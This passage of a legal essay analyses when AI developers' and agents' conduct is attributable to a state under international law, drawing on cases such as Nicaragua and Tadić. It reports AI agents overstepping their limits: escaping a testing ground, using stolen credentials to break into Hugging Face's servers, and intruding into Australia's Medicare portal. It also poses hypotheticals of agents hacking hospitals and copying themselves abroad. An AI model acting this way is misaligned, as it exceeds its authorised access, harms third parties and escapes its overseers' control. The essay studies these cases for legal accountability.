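| Content of the powers | Whether the body may perform sovereign acts or only commercial ones | The main factor; a right to use force or restrain people strongly suggests a governmental power |
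| How the law confers them | By statute, regulation, decree or contract | No bearing on whether the task is governmental |
| Their purpose | Public or private goals | Relevant but too broad, since education and the post also serve the public |
| Accountability to government | How much public oversight there is | A weak guide; lack of oversight should not excuse the state |

Maddocks is right to be wary of the last pointer, government oversight. If a government gives a company the power to detain people and then fails to supervise it, the argument for holding the state responsible becomes stronger. Close oversight should probably count as evidence that a power is governmental, but its absence should count for little.

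The Commission's examples are easier to apply than its general guidance. Private prison guards may exercise powers of detention and discipline under a court's sentence or prison regulations. Private or state-owned airlines may have delegated powers over immigration control or quarantine. The Commission also mentions an Iranian charitable foundation that could identify property for seizure. All three can make binding decisions about other people or their property.

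Maddocks adds a "private person" test to the pointers. If a company could lawfully do the same work for a private client, the work is probably not governmental. A company may sell software to private clients or collect publicly available information for them, but it needs the state's authority to gather intelligence by intrusive methods. The test comes from the law of state immunity, which protects states from being sued in foreign courts over their sovereign acts. The United Kingdom told the Commission that principles developed for immunity do not necessarily suit state responsibility.

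Even if the answer is no, Maddocks thinks the context can still make the conduct governmental. A firm may lawfully guard a mining company's site in a dangerous country, but she thinks that guarding military assets there for a government is more likely to be governmental. She relies on English immunity cases in which judges treated medical and educational services at American air bases in Britain as sovereign activities. On this approach, even catering in a war zone might sometimes count as governmental, though other scholars disagree. So wide a reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's narrow category.

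### Whether the company was using the power

Companies with governmental powers also do ordinary business. When a railway company has its own police, their conduct is an act of the state, but selling tickets and buying rolling stock are not. Similarly, Maddocks would attribute a contractor's interrogations at a detention facility to the state, but not its catering and cleaning.

Most of the case law on this condition comes from investment arbitration, in which foreign investors bring claims against states under treaties that protect their investments. These investors have often dealt with a state agency or company, and they argue that its conduct was the state's. Viñuales discusses several of the awards, including two from the summer of 2016, in cases against Poland, that reached opposite results on similar facts.

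In Almås v. Poland, the Polish Agricultural Property Agency terminated the investors' lease of state farmland. The tribunal, which Crawford chaired, accepted that the agency had granted the lease under its statutory powers. But any landlord can terminate a lease, so the termination was not an exercise of public power and was not attributable to Poland under Article 5. The tribunal reached this result despite the investors' arguments that the termination was unlawful and that the agency had policy reasons for it.

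Less than seven weeks later, another tribunal decided Flemingo DutyFree v. Poland, in which the Polish Airports State Enterprise had also terminated a lease. It held that the termination was an exercise of public power because, in the circumstances, it involved defence and communications. The tribunal also classified the enterprise as a de facto organ, a body so dependent on the state that international law treats it as part of the state. Viñuales points out that a body cannot be both a state organ and an Article 5 entity. This confusion makes Flemingo a less reliable guide than Almås.

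In Hamester v. Ghana, an investor complained about its dealings with the Ghana Cocoa Board. The tribunal insisted on examining "each and every act" separately. The board had negotiated cocoa prices with the investor rather than imposing them, which suggested a commercial relationship. The tribunal also regarded a dispute between shareholders as a normal part of business and held that breaking a contract is not in itself an exercise of governmental authority.

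In Tulip Real Estate v. Turkey, the investor argued that Emlak, a real estate company, exercised governmental authority because a zoning law gave it preferential treatment for construction permits and land purchases. The tribunal disagreed because these advantages gave Emlak no authority over any other person or object.

### AI developers that work for governments

Training AI models and selling access to them does not meet the second condition. Private companies do both for private clients, and Maddocks treats even selling software to a state or installing a computer network for its military as commercial. If a country required a licence to train the most powerful models, this should not make training governmental. Banks also need licences, but that does not mean they lend money on behalf of the state. Crawford's version of the private person test avoids treating an activity as governmental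 merely because it requires a licence, since it asks whether the state ordinarily reserves the power for itself.

Government support for a developer, such as tax breaks, cheap public land or faster permits for its data centres, would not be enough either. Under the reasoning in Tulip, these are benefits, not powers over others.

OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal is an example of conduct by an ordinary developer that falls well outside Article 5. The agent was doing research that any university or newspaper might do, and nothing in the reported facts suggests that American law had empowered OpenAI to do it on the government's behalf. Even if OpenAI had been exercising governmental powers under an unrelated contract, the intrusion would not have been part of that work.

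Cyber defence is less clear, because much of it is ordinary commercial work. A developer that uses its model to look for weaknesses in an agency's office network is doing what security firms do for any customer. Maddocks would classify the work as governmental if the network supported the state's air defences, because the work would then be closely connected with military activity. She would do the same for an offensive operation that physically damaged foreign computers or stopped them from working.

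Suppose an agency contracts with a developer to defend its networks and pursue intruders back to their own computers, and the developer's model deletes data on a server in another country. Private companies generally may not do this for private clients, because many countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, prohibit such "hacking back". The contract would therefore delegate a power that the state normally keeps for itself, and the deletion would probably be an act of the state. Whether the deletion breached an obligation would depend on how far sovereignty extends in cyberspace, which is disputed. If the model attacked a server the contract did not cover, that would raise the question of exceeded authority under Article 7.

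Attribution would also depend on the form of the law. Some commentators have proposed that governments keep a list of approved firms that may hack back for victims, and Maddocks thinks those firms' conduct would probably be attributable to the state. But a statute that allowed every victim of hacking to strike back would look more like a law on self-defence, which the Commission expressly excluded from Article 5. A government that wanted its AI companies to be aggressive without being responsible for their conduct would therefore have a reason to prefer the general statute. Other states could still complain about the statute itself, since passing it is an act of the legislature.

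Companies also take part in "takedowns" of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Microsoft carried out six before it began to collaborate on them with the American government. It applied to the courts for permission, and Maddocks considers whether a court order can count as empowerment by law. The wording of Article 5 might allow this, because courts are state organs, but she notes that American law enforcement agencies need court approval for the same operations. This suggests that the order is a check on the operation rather than a delegation of public power. The same would be true of an order allowing a developer to use its model against a botnet.

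Maddocks treats interrogating detainees and analyzing intelligence for military operations as inherently governmental. A 2011 American policy document on outsourcing, which she cites, is narrower on intelligence, listing the direction and control of intelligence operations as inherently governmental. A company whose staff run a model over intercepted messages and send the results to an agency would fall within her category, but not clearly within the American one.

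Whether analysis alone counts as governmental authority may not matter much in practice. A report that wrongly identifies somebody as a terrorist seldom breaches an international obligation by itself. If the army relies on the report and kills that person, the strike is clearly attributable to the state because the army is a state organ. Article 5 would be more useful to a claimant if the company also collected the information, for example by using its model to break into a foreign telephone network for the agency.

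Decisions about individuals probably fit Article 5 best. For example, a border agency might contract with a developer to screen travellers, and the developer's model might refuse people entry without an official reviewing the refusals. Only a state can refuse somebody entry to its territory, so this power is clearly governmental under the private person test. It also resembles the powers of the airlines in the Commission's example. The same reasoning applies to a company that decides who qualifies for a state benefit, because a private charity can refuse to give somebody money but cannot decide what they are entitled to under public law.

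If an official makes each decision and uses the model only for advice, the decision is the official's and falls under Article 4. The state is responsible in either case, so it cannot avoid responsibility by automating or outsourcing the decision. The developer's other conduct remains private. If it sells the border agency's software to a foreign airline and the software fails, neither the sale nor the failure is an act of the state, even though the same model decides who may enter the country.

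The obligation breached in such cases might be a duty under a human rights treaty not to discriminate. Discrimination would be a very different harm from the loss of control that proposed red lines for AI are often meant to prevent. A developer that performs governmental functions every day can still be acting privately when one of its experimental models escapes onto the internet.

### Private auditors of AI models

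Governments have also begun to give private bodies a role in checking AI models. An auditor may fit Article 5 better than the developer it audits, because checking whether companies comply with the law is traditionally the work of public inspectors. A statute may also name the auditor's function, require it to serve the public and make it report to the government. The fit depends on the powers the auditor receives, which can change considerably while a bill is going through the legislature, as they did in California's recent legislation.

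An early version of California's SB 813 would have allowed the state's Attorney General to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that did not meet their requirements. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

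There would have been a good argument that such an organization was exercising governmental authority. Its certificate, unlike a private consultant's favourable opinion, would have changed the legal position of people who had never dealt with it, by making it harder for them to win a lawsuit. The organization would also have acted under a specific statute and reported every year to the legislature and the Attorney General.

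The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations must report annually to the agency and the legislature. The official summary of the final version does not mention certificates or a presumption of reasonable care. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

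The subject of the audits sounds governmental. The California State Assembly's *SB 813*, an analysis of a version of the bill from earlier in 2026, defined them to include audits of whether an AI system complies with state law. But a law firm can also advise a company on legal compliance. If the developer can decline the audit and the auditor's conclusion binds nobody, the auditor has expertise and official recognition but no apparent power over others. Under the reasoning in Tulip, the auditor's conduct would probably not be attributable to the state under Article 5.

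Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Registration alone is closer to the general regulation of a profession, which the Commission excluded from Article 5. Doctors and accountants also have to meet official standards, and this doesn't make them agents of the state.

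The same considerations apply to Illinois's SB 315, also signed in 2026, and to any later law on AI audits. A compulsory audit would strengthen the case for attribution but might not be enough by itself. Many countries require companies to have their accounts audited, but the accountants are still generally considered private professionals. The case would be much stronger if a developer needed the auditor's approval to release a model, or if the auditor could enter its premises and demand documents.

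Conduct under these laws could still be attributed to the United States even though they are state laws and not federal ones. In Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan, the tribunal attributed the conduct of provincial authorities in Balochistan to Pakistan, even though the province had its own legal personality. California's Government Operations Agency is likewise an organ of the United States for this purpose. If the agency chose an obviously incompetent auditor, that choice would be attributable to the United States under Article 4, even if the auditor had no governmental power.

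If a future law did give auditors such power, only the audit would be attributable to the state. Suppose a treaty forbids AI models from copying themselves onto foreign servers without permission. An auditor approves a model after a careless test, and the model later copies itself onto servers in another country. The approval is an act of the state that empowered the auditor, but the copying is still the act of a private developer because nobody gave the developer any public power. The injured state would have to show that the careless approval itself breached an obligation, most likely a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

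An auditor's dependence on the developer could help to prove carelessness. METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which the company provided for free, and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR had no public powers, so Article 5 does not apply to its investigation. But if a state let an auditor decide whether a model was safe to release, and the auditor worked in the same way, any resulting weakness in the audit would be attributable to the state as well.

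A foreign developer might have an easier claim than a state injured by the model. If an auditor with power over releases refused to approve a foreign company's model while approving similar domestic ones, the refusal would be an act of the state and might breach a treaty that protects foreign investors from discrimination. A disagreement over the auditor's fee would be an ordinary commercial dispute, like the termination of the farm lease in Almås.

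## Companies acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8)

Article 8 attributes the conduct of a person or group to a state if they are "in fact acting on the instructions of" the state, or if the state directs or controls that conduct. A company can therefore act for a state even if it has no public powers.

Under Article 8, a claimant needs evidence of the dealings between officials and the company. The Commission wrote in its commentary that there must be "a real link" between whoever acted and the machinery of the state. Unlike Article 5, Article 8 does not require a law that gave the company its authority, and the company's work need not be governmental.

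Most cases involve people whom a government uses as auxiliaries outside its army and police, such as "volunteers" it sends to a neighbouring country. The Commission also cites claims over the explosions at Black Tom and Kingsland, two American munitions sites that German agents sabotaged during the First World War. A claims commission held Germany responsible in 1939.

### Instructions, direction and control

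Kubo Mačák argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* that "instructions", "direction" and "control" are three separate tests, though many lawyers treat them as one or two. The drafting history supports him. In 1974 Ago proposed to cover people acting "on behalf of" a state, meaning people whom state organs had appointed for a particular task. In 1998 Crawford proposed broader wording, "direction and control", partly because express instructions are very hard to prove when the operation is obviously unlawful. The Commission's drafting committee then changed "and" to "or" so that a claimant would not have to prove both.

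Some evidence suggests that direction and control are a single standard. The Commission's commentary discusses them together, and Crawford later treated them as one standard in his book. Antonio Cassese, a judge in the Tadić case, instead grouped direction with instructions, because both involve ordering people to do something. But Article 17, on states that cause other states to break the law, applies to a state that "directs and controls" another, so the Commission evidently could have required both in Article 8 and did not.

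The Commission wrote that any one of instructions, direction or control is enough, but that each must relate to the conduct that breached the obligation. A claimant who proves direction must therefore still connect it to the particular operation. Direction is most useful as a separate test when officials guide a project for months without giving an order that a claimant could quote.

Instructions are the simplest of the three. A state decides on an act and tells a private party to carry it out. Mačák's example is a government that tells a university's IT department to overwhelm a particular target with internet traffic. The state need not specify every detail. If it keeps its instructions vague on purpose, it takes the risk that the private party will interpret them in an unlawful way. But the instructions must show that the state wanted to authorise the unlawful conduct.

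A state's encouragement alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state. Before militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini called on young Iranians "to expand with all their might their attacks against the United States and Israel". The International Court of Justice held that this general call did not authorise the specific operation of seizing the embassy. Mačák applies the same reasoning to the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia, during which Russian agents reportedly urged on patriotic hackers in chatrooms. Even if they did, the hackers' attacks would not have been Russia's acts. The agents' messages would have been Russia's acts, but no general rule of international law prohibits inciting others to do wrong. Likewise, a minister who urges the country's AI companies to outdo a foreign rival has not instructed them to break into the rival's servers.

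Direction requires a continuing relationship. Crawford suggested in a footnote that, within such a relationship, even "suggestion or innuendo" from officials might make the state responsible. Mačák doubts that states would accept this, and the Commission also seems to exclude it. For the meaning of "direction" and "control", the Commission refers readers of Article 8 to its commentary on Article 17 (*Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act*). There, direction means actually directing an operation, which does not include suggestion, and control means domination over the wrongful conduct, which is more than oversight.

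Mačák thinks that threats or inducements are good evidence of direction because they show that the private party is subordinate to the state. He bases this on a 2005 decision of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, in a dispute over whether South Korea had directed private creditors to rescue a chipmaker. The Appellate Body was interpreting a treaty on subsidies, so its decision applies to Article 8 only by analogy. The analogy is useful for AI developers because they are more likely to receive contracts and warnings from a government than orders.

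His main example of direction, the Stuxnet computer worm, is less convincing. The worm reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and most observers suspect the United States and Israel were behind it. Separate teams, some reportedly linked to cybercrime, wrote parts of the code, probably without knowing about the larger project. Mačák argues that the states' guidance of these teams was too continuous to count as instructions and too loose to count as control. But writing part of a worm is different from attacking a nuclear plant. If officials launched the finished worm, the attack was the state's own act, and the state is responsible for it even if the programmers' work is not attributed to the state.

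### Nicaragua and effective control

The leading case on control is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States supported the contras, armed groups trying to overthrow Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued in 1984, and the United States withdrew from the case after the Court decided that it had jurisdiction.

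Latin American operatives paid by the Central Intelligence Agency carried out some of the attacks, hitting ports and oil installations, including fuel tanks at Corinto in October 1983. American agents planned the raids, instructed the operatives and supported them during the operations. The Court held the United States responsible for these attacks. Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail, whose reading Mačák mentions, think the Court in effect found effective control over the operatives. If they are right, the test is difficult but not impossible to satisfy.

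The United States financed, organised, trained, supplied and equipped the contras. It gave them intelligence about Sandinista troops and helped them choose targets and plan operations. The CIA also gave them a manual on psychological warfare, with advice on how to "neutralize" local officials. Nicaragua accused the contras of killing, torturing and kidnapping civilians, and argued that these were acts of the United States because it controlled the contras.

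The Court disagreed. It held that American participation, even if "preponderant or decisive", did not show that the United States had directed or enforced the abuses, which the contras could have committed without its control. To hold the United States responsible for them, Nicaragua would have had to prove that it had "effective control" of the military or paramilitary operations in which they occurred. The Court also considered whether the contras were so dependent on the United States that they amounted to one of its organs, and found that they were not.

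The United States could have put pressure on the contras at any time by threatening to cut off its aid, but the Court did not consider this potential for control to be evidence of actual control. The United States was still responsible for what its own officials had done. It breached its obligations to Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, and it encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by distributing the manual, although those breaches were not its own acts.

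Effective control requires the state to control the operation during which the wrongful act occurs, though not each shot fired. According to Stefan Talmon, whom Mačák quotes, the state must be able to control the beginning, course and end of an operation. By this standard, Mačák thinks that the Russian government's reported patronage of a cybercrime group, and China's funding of universities allegedly involved in hacking, would not amount to effective control.

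### Tadić and overall control

The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had abused and killed prisoners and civilians in north-western Bosnia in 1992. The tribunal could convict him of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect victims of war, only if the war there was international. The war would count as international if the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the government in Belgrade.

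The tribunal's Appeals Chamber decided that the Court had been wrong to require effective control in every case. For an organised military group, the Chamber required only "overall control", meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as financing and equipping it. The state did not have to issue instructions for particular operations. On this test, the Chamber found that Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army, and it convicted Tadić of the grave breaches.

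The Chamber kept a stricter standard for individuals and for groups without a military structure. It reasoned that members of an organised group obey its commanders and rules, so a state that controls the group can be expected to control them too. Nobody can assume this about a private person, so the claimant has to prove that the state gave specific instructions for the act or endorsed it afterwards.

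A developer does not fit neatly into this division. It has managers and rules that its staff are supposed to follow, so the Chamber's reasoning applies to it better than to the loose groups of hackers that Mačák discusses. But the Chamber was writing about armies and armed bands, so a claimant who relied on *Tadić* against a developer's home state would have to persuade a tribunal to extend a disputed test to companies.

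### Srebrenica and the Court's answer

On 11 July 1995, the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the UN Security Council had declared a "safe area" in 1993. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. Bosnia had already sued the Yugoslav state whose legal identity Serbia later continued. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice found that the killings were genocide and had to decide whether they were Serbia's act.

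Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serb army weapons and money, and the Yugoslav army had kept paying the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers. The Court found that this was not enough to make the Bosnian Serb army an organ of the Yugoslav state. Under Article 8, which it accepted as customary law, it then asked whether Belgrade had given instructions for, or exercised effective control over, each operation in which the violations occurred. The Court was not persuaded that it had. Everything indicated that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided, without instructions from Belgrade, to kill the men of Srebrenica.

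Bosnia argued that the Court should apply a looser test to genocide, which consists of many acts over a long period. The Court replied that the rules on attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. Even if a proposed AI red line concerns a catastrophic harm, the gravity of crossing it would not by itself make the developer's conduct easier to attribute to a state.

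Bosnia also relied on *Tadić*, but the Court rejected that case's overall control test for state responsibility, for three reasons. First, the Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals and had no need to rule on the responsibility of states. Second, the degree of state involvement that makes a war international can differ from the degree that makes a particular act the state's own, so the Court accepted that overall control might suit the classification of wars. Third, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the Court thought overall control stretched the connection between a state and the wrongful act "almost to breaking point".

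The last reason is the most important, because it would apply even if a court with wider jurisdiction had proposed the test. The International Court of Justice nevertheless found that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent the genocide. That finding did not depend on treating the killings as Serbia's act.

### Whether effective control is too strict

The most serious objection is that governments can plan around the test, for example by taking care not to know the details of what their proxies do. Eatwell (2019), in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, argues that states which sponsor terrorism or international crimes will avoid direct responsibility by keeping their proxies at arm's length. Scott Shackelford and Richard Andres similarly argue that the test makes it "far too easy" for governments to hide what they do in cyber operations.

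Mačák replies that a looser test would make it easier to accuse a rival without good evidence, and that such accusations could escalate a conflict. He also points out that states have not adopted a looser test for cyber operations. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, whom he cites, suggest this is because the strict test leaves states a safe zone in which to sponsor private operations. That explains why the law has not changed, but it hardly justifies keeping the strict test.

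Scholars also disagree about how firmly the Commission endorsed effective control. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, write that the Commission adopted the Court's standard rather than the Yugoslavia tribunal's. Mačák reads the commentary as leaving some room, since the Commission called the question one "for appreciation in each case". He is right about the wording, but a claimant before the Court would now have to persuade it to depart from its 2007 judgment.

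Eatwell proposes making a state responsible for its own complicity in an armed group's acts, instead of replacing the test with overall control. Her proposal builds on existing duties in humanitarian and human rights law not to encourage or facilitate certain acts. It deals with the arm's-length problem more directly, because a state could no longer protect itself by leaving the decisions to the group. It would be less useful against a government that helps an AI developer whose model breaks into a foreign network in peacetime, because a claimant would first have to find a duty not to facilitate that kind of intrusion.

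For developers, the overall control test would probably change less than its supporters hope. It requires a state to help organise or plan a group's operations as well as support it, so a government that only pays for data centres would not meet it either. Overall control and effective control would give different results mainly for a developer that plans intrusions together with an intelligence agency but chooses and runs each one itself. Mačák gives a similar example, in which a state supplies hackers with its own malware and coordinates their choice of targets. He thinks this would satisfy overall control but not effective control. Overall control seems the fairer test in that case.

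### One intrusion, six degrees of involvement

Suppose a private developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in another country. The intrusion is the same in every row of the table, but the developer's home state is more closely involved in each row than in the one before. The developer runs the agent in every row. If a government agency ran it, Article 4 would apply instead.

| What the state did | Is a test in Article 8 met? | Why |
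|---|---|---|
| It regulates all AI developers. | No | The rules are general and do not ask for the intrusion. |
| It gives the developer subsidies and computing power. | No | Money and equipment were not enough for the contras. |
| One of its agencies buys access to the developer's models. | No | The agency asked for a service, and the intrusion was not part of it. |
| Officials test the model before release, or approve the release. | No | They approved a product, not an operation, and oversight is not control. |
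| An agency hires the developer to build offensive cyber tools. | Not usually; direction or instructions if the agency's guidance or orders extend to the intrusion | Building a tool is different from using it on a hospital. |
| An official picks the hospital as the target and the developer agrees to attack it. | Yes, instructions | The state decided on the act and the developer carried it out. |

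These answers depend on the relationship between the state and the company that runs the agent, so the agent's autonomy does not change them. According to Nayak and colleagues, the test of effective control is the same whether a human or a machine performed the act.

A claimant is most likely to overreach when relying on a state's subsidies or computing power to show control. Suppose the agent runs in a government-owned data centre and officials could switch it off. That power alone would not show that the state was running the agent, even though it looks like more control than the United States had over the contras. The Court refused to infer actual control of the contras from the possibility of cutting off their aid. The claimant would have a stronger case if officials watched the intrusion as it happened and decided at each stage whether the agent should continue, because they would then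 come close to controlling how the operation began, proceeded and ended.

If an analyst at a state agency tells a model the agency has bought access to to break into a hospital's network, the intrusion is the analyst's act, and so the state's under Article 4. The purchase matters very little to that result, or to whether the developer's own conduct is attributed to the state. A government that is a developer's largest customer has more influence over it than a small customer does, but customers do not usually control what a company does for itself.

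An official's approval of the model's release does not by itself make the intrusion an act of the state under Article 8. The model may well have needed an official's signature to reach the public, but that makes the approval only one cause of the intrusion, and Article 8 requires instructions, direction or control. The approval would be evidence of direction if officials gave it knowing that the developer planned to use the model against the hospital, and had encouraged the plan. An honest but careless approval is the official's own conduct, and an injured state might be able to complain about it separately.

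The contract for cyber tools is the hardest case, and the answer depends on its terms. If the developer only delivers software, the agency's later use of it is an act of the state, but the developer's use of its own copy is not. If the developer tests the tools on foreign networks of its own choosing, a claimant could argue that the agency was directing it, for example by making payment depend on successful intrusions. The argument would be stronger if the agency reviewed each intrusion and suggested what to try next. If the agency orders access to hospital systems in a particular country and lets the developer choose which hospitals, the instructions, though broad, are probably sufficient because they show that the state wanted this kind of unlawful conduct. A claimant might also use Article 5 if domestic law empowered the agency to delegate such work.

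When an official picks the target, the instruction can take any form, including a text message or a remark at a meeting that both sides understood as an instruction. It also does not matter if the agent worked out for itself how to get in. The case is harder when an official picks one target and the agent attacks another, because this raises the question of whether the agent exceeded its authority.

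Article 8 has no nationality requirement, so the state in the last row need not be the developer's home state. If an official of another government secretly persuaded engineers at a Californian company to attack the hospital, the attack would be that government's act. The United States would at most have failed in its own duty to prevent it.

### What governments had asked of developers by late 2026

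The US government's requests to developers during 2026 were mostly about access and safety, so they fall in the upper rows of the table. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, sets a policy of working "collaboratively with the private sector" on cyber defence. It encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

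Early access gives officials knowledge of a model but doesn't make the state responsible for what the developer does with it. Because the scheme is voluntary, it is an even weaker basis for attribution than a system in which officials approve each release. What officials learn could still matter for the state's own duty to prevent harm, since a government that has tested a model will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the model's behavior.

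The framework behind the order is not public. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), advocates of AI regulation urged Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Nothing suggests that the framework contains instructions to carry out operations abroad. But a foreign government trying to learn what US officials had asked of a developer would have to rely on the US government's and the developer's descriptions of the framework.

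On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an accord to "self-police" AI development. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because these are promises about how a company supervises itself, a developer is not carrying out an operation for the government whether it keeps them or breaks them. Even if the government appointed someone to check compliance, this would be oversight, which the Commission distinguished from control.

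In early 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic were in dispute over the limits that Anthropic places on military use of its models, in particular for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. A developer that can refuse its government on such a point is not subordinate to it on that point.

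If a developer gave in to similar pressure, a claimant could use Mačák's argument that threats and inducements are evidence of direction. But the state would have directed the developer only to remove a restriction from its contract. The military's later use of the model would be an act of the state under Article 4, so the claimant would not need Article 8. The pressure would matter more if the government wanted the company's staff to run the operations that the company had refused to support.

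### Orders to hold back

Governments may increasingly order developers not to take certain steps, such as releasing a dangerous model or connecting an agent to the internet. If a developer ignores such an order and the agent gets into the hospital's network, a claimant might argue that the state was directing the developer because it had given the developer an order.

This argument is inconsistent with the last words of Article 8, which require the person to be acting under the state's direction "in carrying out the conduct". The conduct here is the intrusion. The state directed the developer to keep the agent offline, which would have prevented the intrusion, so the developer acted against the state's direction. The power to give such an order does not prove control either, just as the United States' power to cut off aid did not prove control over the contras.

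There is also a practical reason to read Article 8 this way. If a state became responsible for conduct by prohibiting it, a government that tried to stop dangerous AI would face more legal risk than one that did nothing, and states would have a reason not to regulate their developers. A rule that a prohibition does not make the state responsible for the prohibited conduct avoids this problem. It is also consistent with the state's duty to prevent harm, which may require such prohibitions.

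Some orders not to act can nevertheless amount to instructions. A government might learn that an agent is inside the hospital's network and tell the developer not to shut the agent down, because the access is useful to its intelligence service. Or it might tell the developer not to warn the hospital. In each case the state has instructed the omission, and an omission can be an internationally wrongful act. Article 11, on conduct that a state adopts as its own, governs whether the original intrusion also becomes the state's act.

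A selective order is more ambiguous. If officials tell a developer to keep its agents out of hospital networks at home but don't mention those abroad, they may be thinking only of the patients they are responsible for. A developer with a long history of secret work for the same officials might take the omission as permission to enter foreign networks. Crawford would perhaps have treated such an order as the kind of innuendo that could make a state responsible. Under the stricter view in the Commission's commentary on Article 17, the order would not be enough without evidence that the officials were actually directing operations abroad.

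### The Medicare incident under Article 8

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 does not appear to meet any of the three tests. There is no report that an American official gave OpenAI's agent its research task, chose the portal or knew about the research, so there were apparently no instructions. Direction would require a continuing relationship in which officials guided such work, and there is no sign of one.

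Control is even harder to argue. OpenAI did not find out about the intrusion until August, almost two months later, and the American government is unlikely to have controlled the beginning, course and end of an operation that the company running the agent had not noticed. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, does not help a claimant, because it encouraged developers to share models before release and this was an internal agent.

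To bring a claim against the United States under Article 8, Australia would need different evidence, such as a message in which a US official asked OpenAI to obtain non-public Australian health data. A request for a report on medicine prices around the world would not be enough, because anyone could lawfully write one from published sources.

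## Acts that no government ordered: exceeded authority and later endorsement (Articles 7 and 11)

The Medicare incident was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond their tasks. In July OpenAI revealed that one of its systems had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, which held information the system needed for its task, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that models of theirs also got into outside systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*

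A government that runs such an agent, or hires a company to run it, could truthfully say it never ordered the break-in. Whether this is a defence depends on who was running the agent.

### Officials who exceed their authority

Article 7 applies to state organs and to bodies that exercise governmental authority under Article 5. If they act in that capacity, their conduct is an act of the state even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its own law or a superior had prohibited what an official did. The conduct remains an act of the state even if other parts of the government later disown it.

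The classic example of exceeded authority is the Caire case of 1929. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Caire, a French national, and when they failed, they took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their status gave them.

Governments accepted this rule partly because of a problem of proof. In 1898, during a dispute with Peru, Italy asked Britain and Spain for their opinions. Spain answered that any other rule would end up authorising abuse, because in most cases it would be practically impossible to prove whether an agent had acted on orders.

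Later decisions in the United Nations collection apply the rule to governments that did not know what their officials were doing, or could not stop them. In 2003 the UN Human Rights Committee held Sri Lanka responsible for the disappearance of a person abducted by an army officer, and considered it irrelevant that the officer's superiors were unaware. In a 2004 case against Moldova and Russia, the European Court of Human Rights wrote that a state's authorities "cannot shelter behind their inability" to impose their will on subordinates. Both bodies were applying human rights treaties, but a government whose military agent ignored its instructions would make much the same excuses.

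Article 7 does not cover what officials do in a private capacity. In the Yeager case (1987), an Iran Air agent asked a passenger's father for extra money to get her onto a flight she had a confirmed ticket for. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal treated this as private conduct, and noted that an official's use of the state's facilities does not by itself make an act official. This is hard to reconcile with the Caire case, where the officers also wanted money for themselves. The difference may be that the officers who killed Caire used powers that only soldiers have.

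Article 7's exclusion of private conduct should rarely help a state whose AI agent has misbehaved. Officials can act for private reasons, such as debts or grudges, but an agent that strays while working for a military unit has no private life. The exclusion would matter if a soldier borrowed the unit's agent to read a former partner's emails. The Commission summed up its test as whether the officials "were acting with apparent authority", but an intrusion over a network has no outward sign of authority, such as a uniform. It would be better to ask whose work the agent was doing when it went astray.

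The Commission added that the distinction between official and private conduct may not matter if the conduct is systematic or recurrent, so that the state knew or should have known of it and should have tried to prevent it. If a ministry's agents go beyond their assigned tasks every few weeks, it can hardly claim that each case is an aberration.

Under Article 7, a state cannot contest attribution on the ground that its agent disobeyed. The disobedience may still be relevant to whether the state breached an obligation, for example if the obligation requires intent.

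### Contractors who go beyond their instructions

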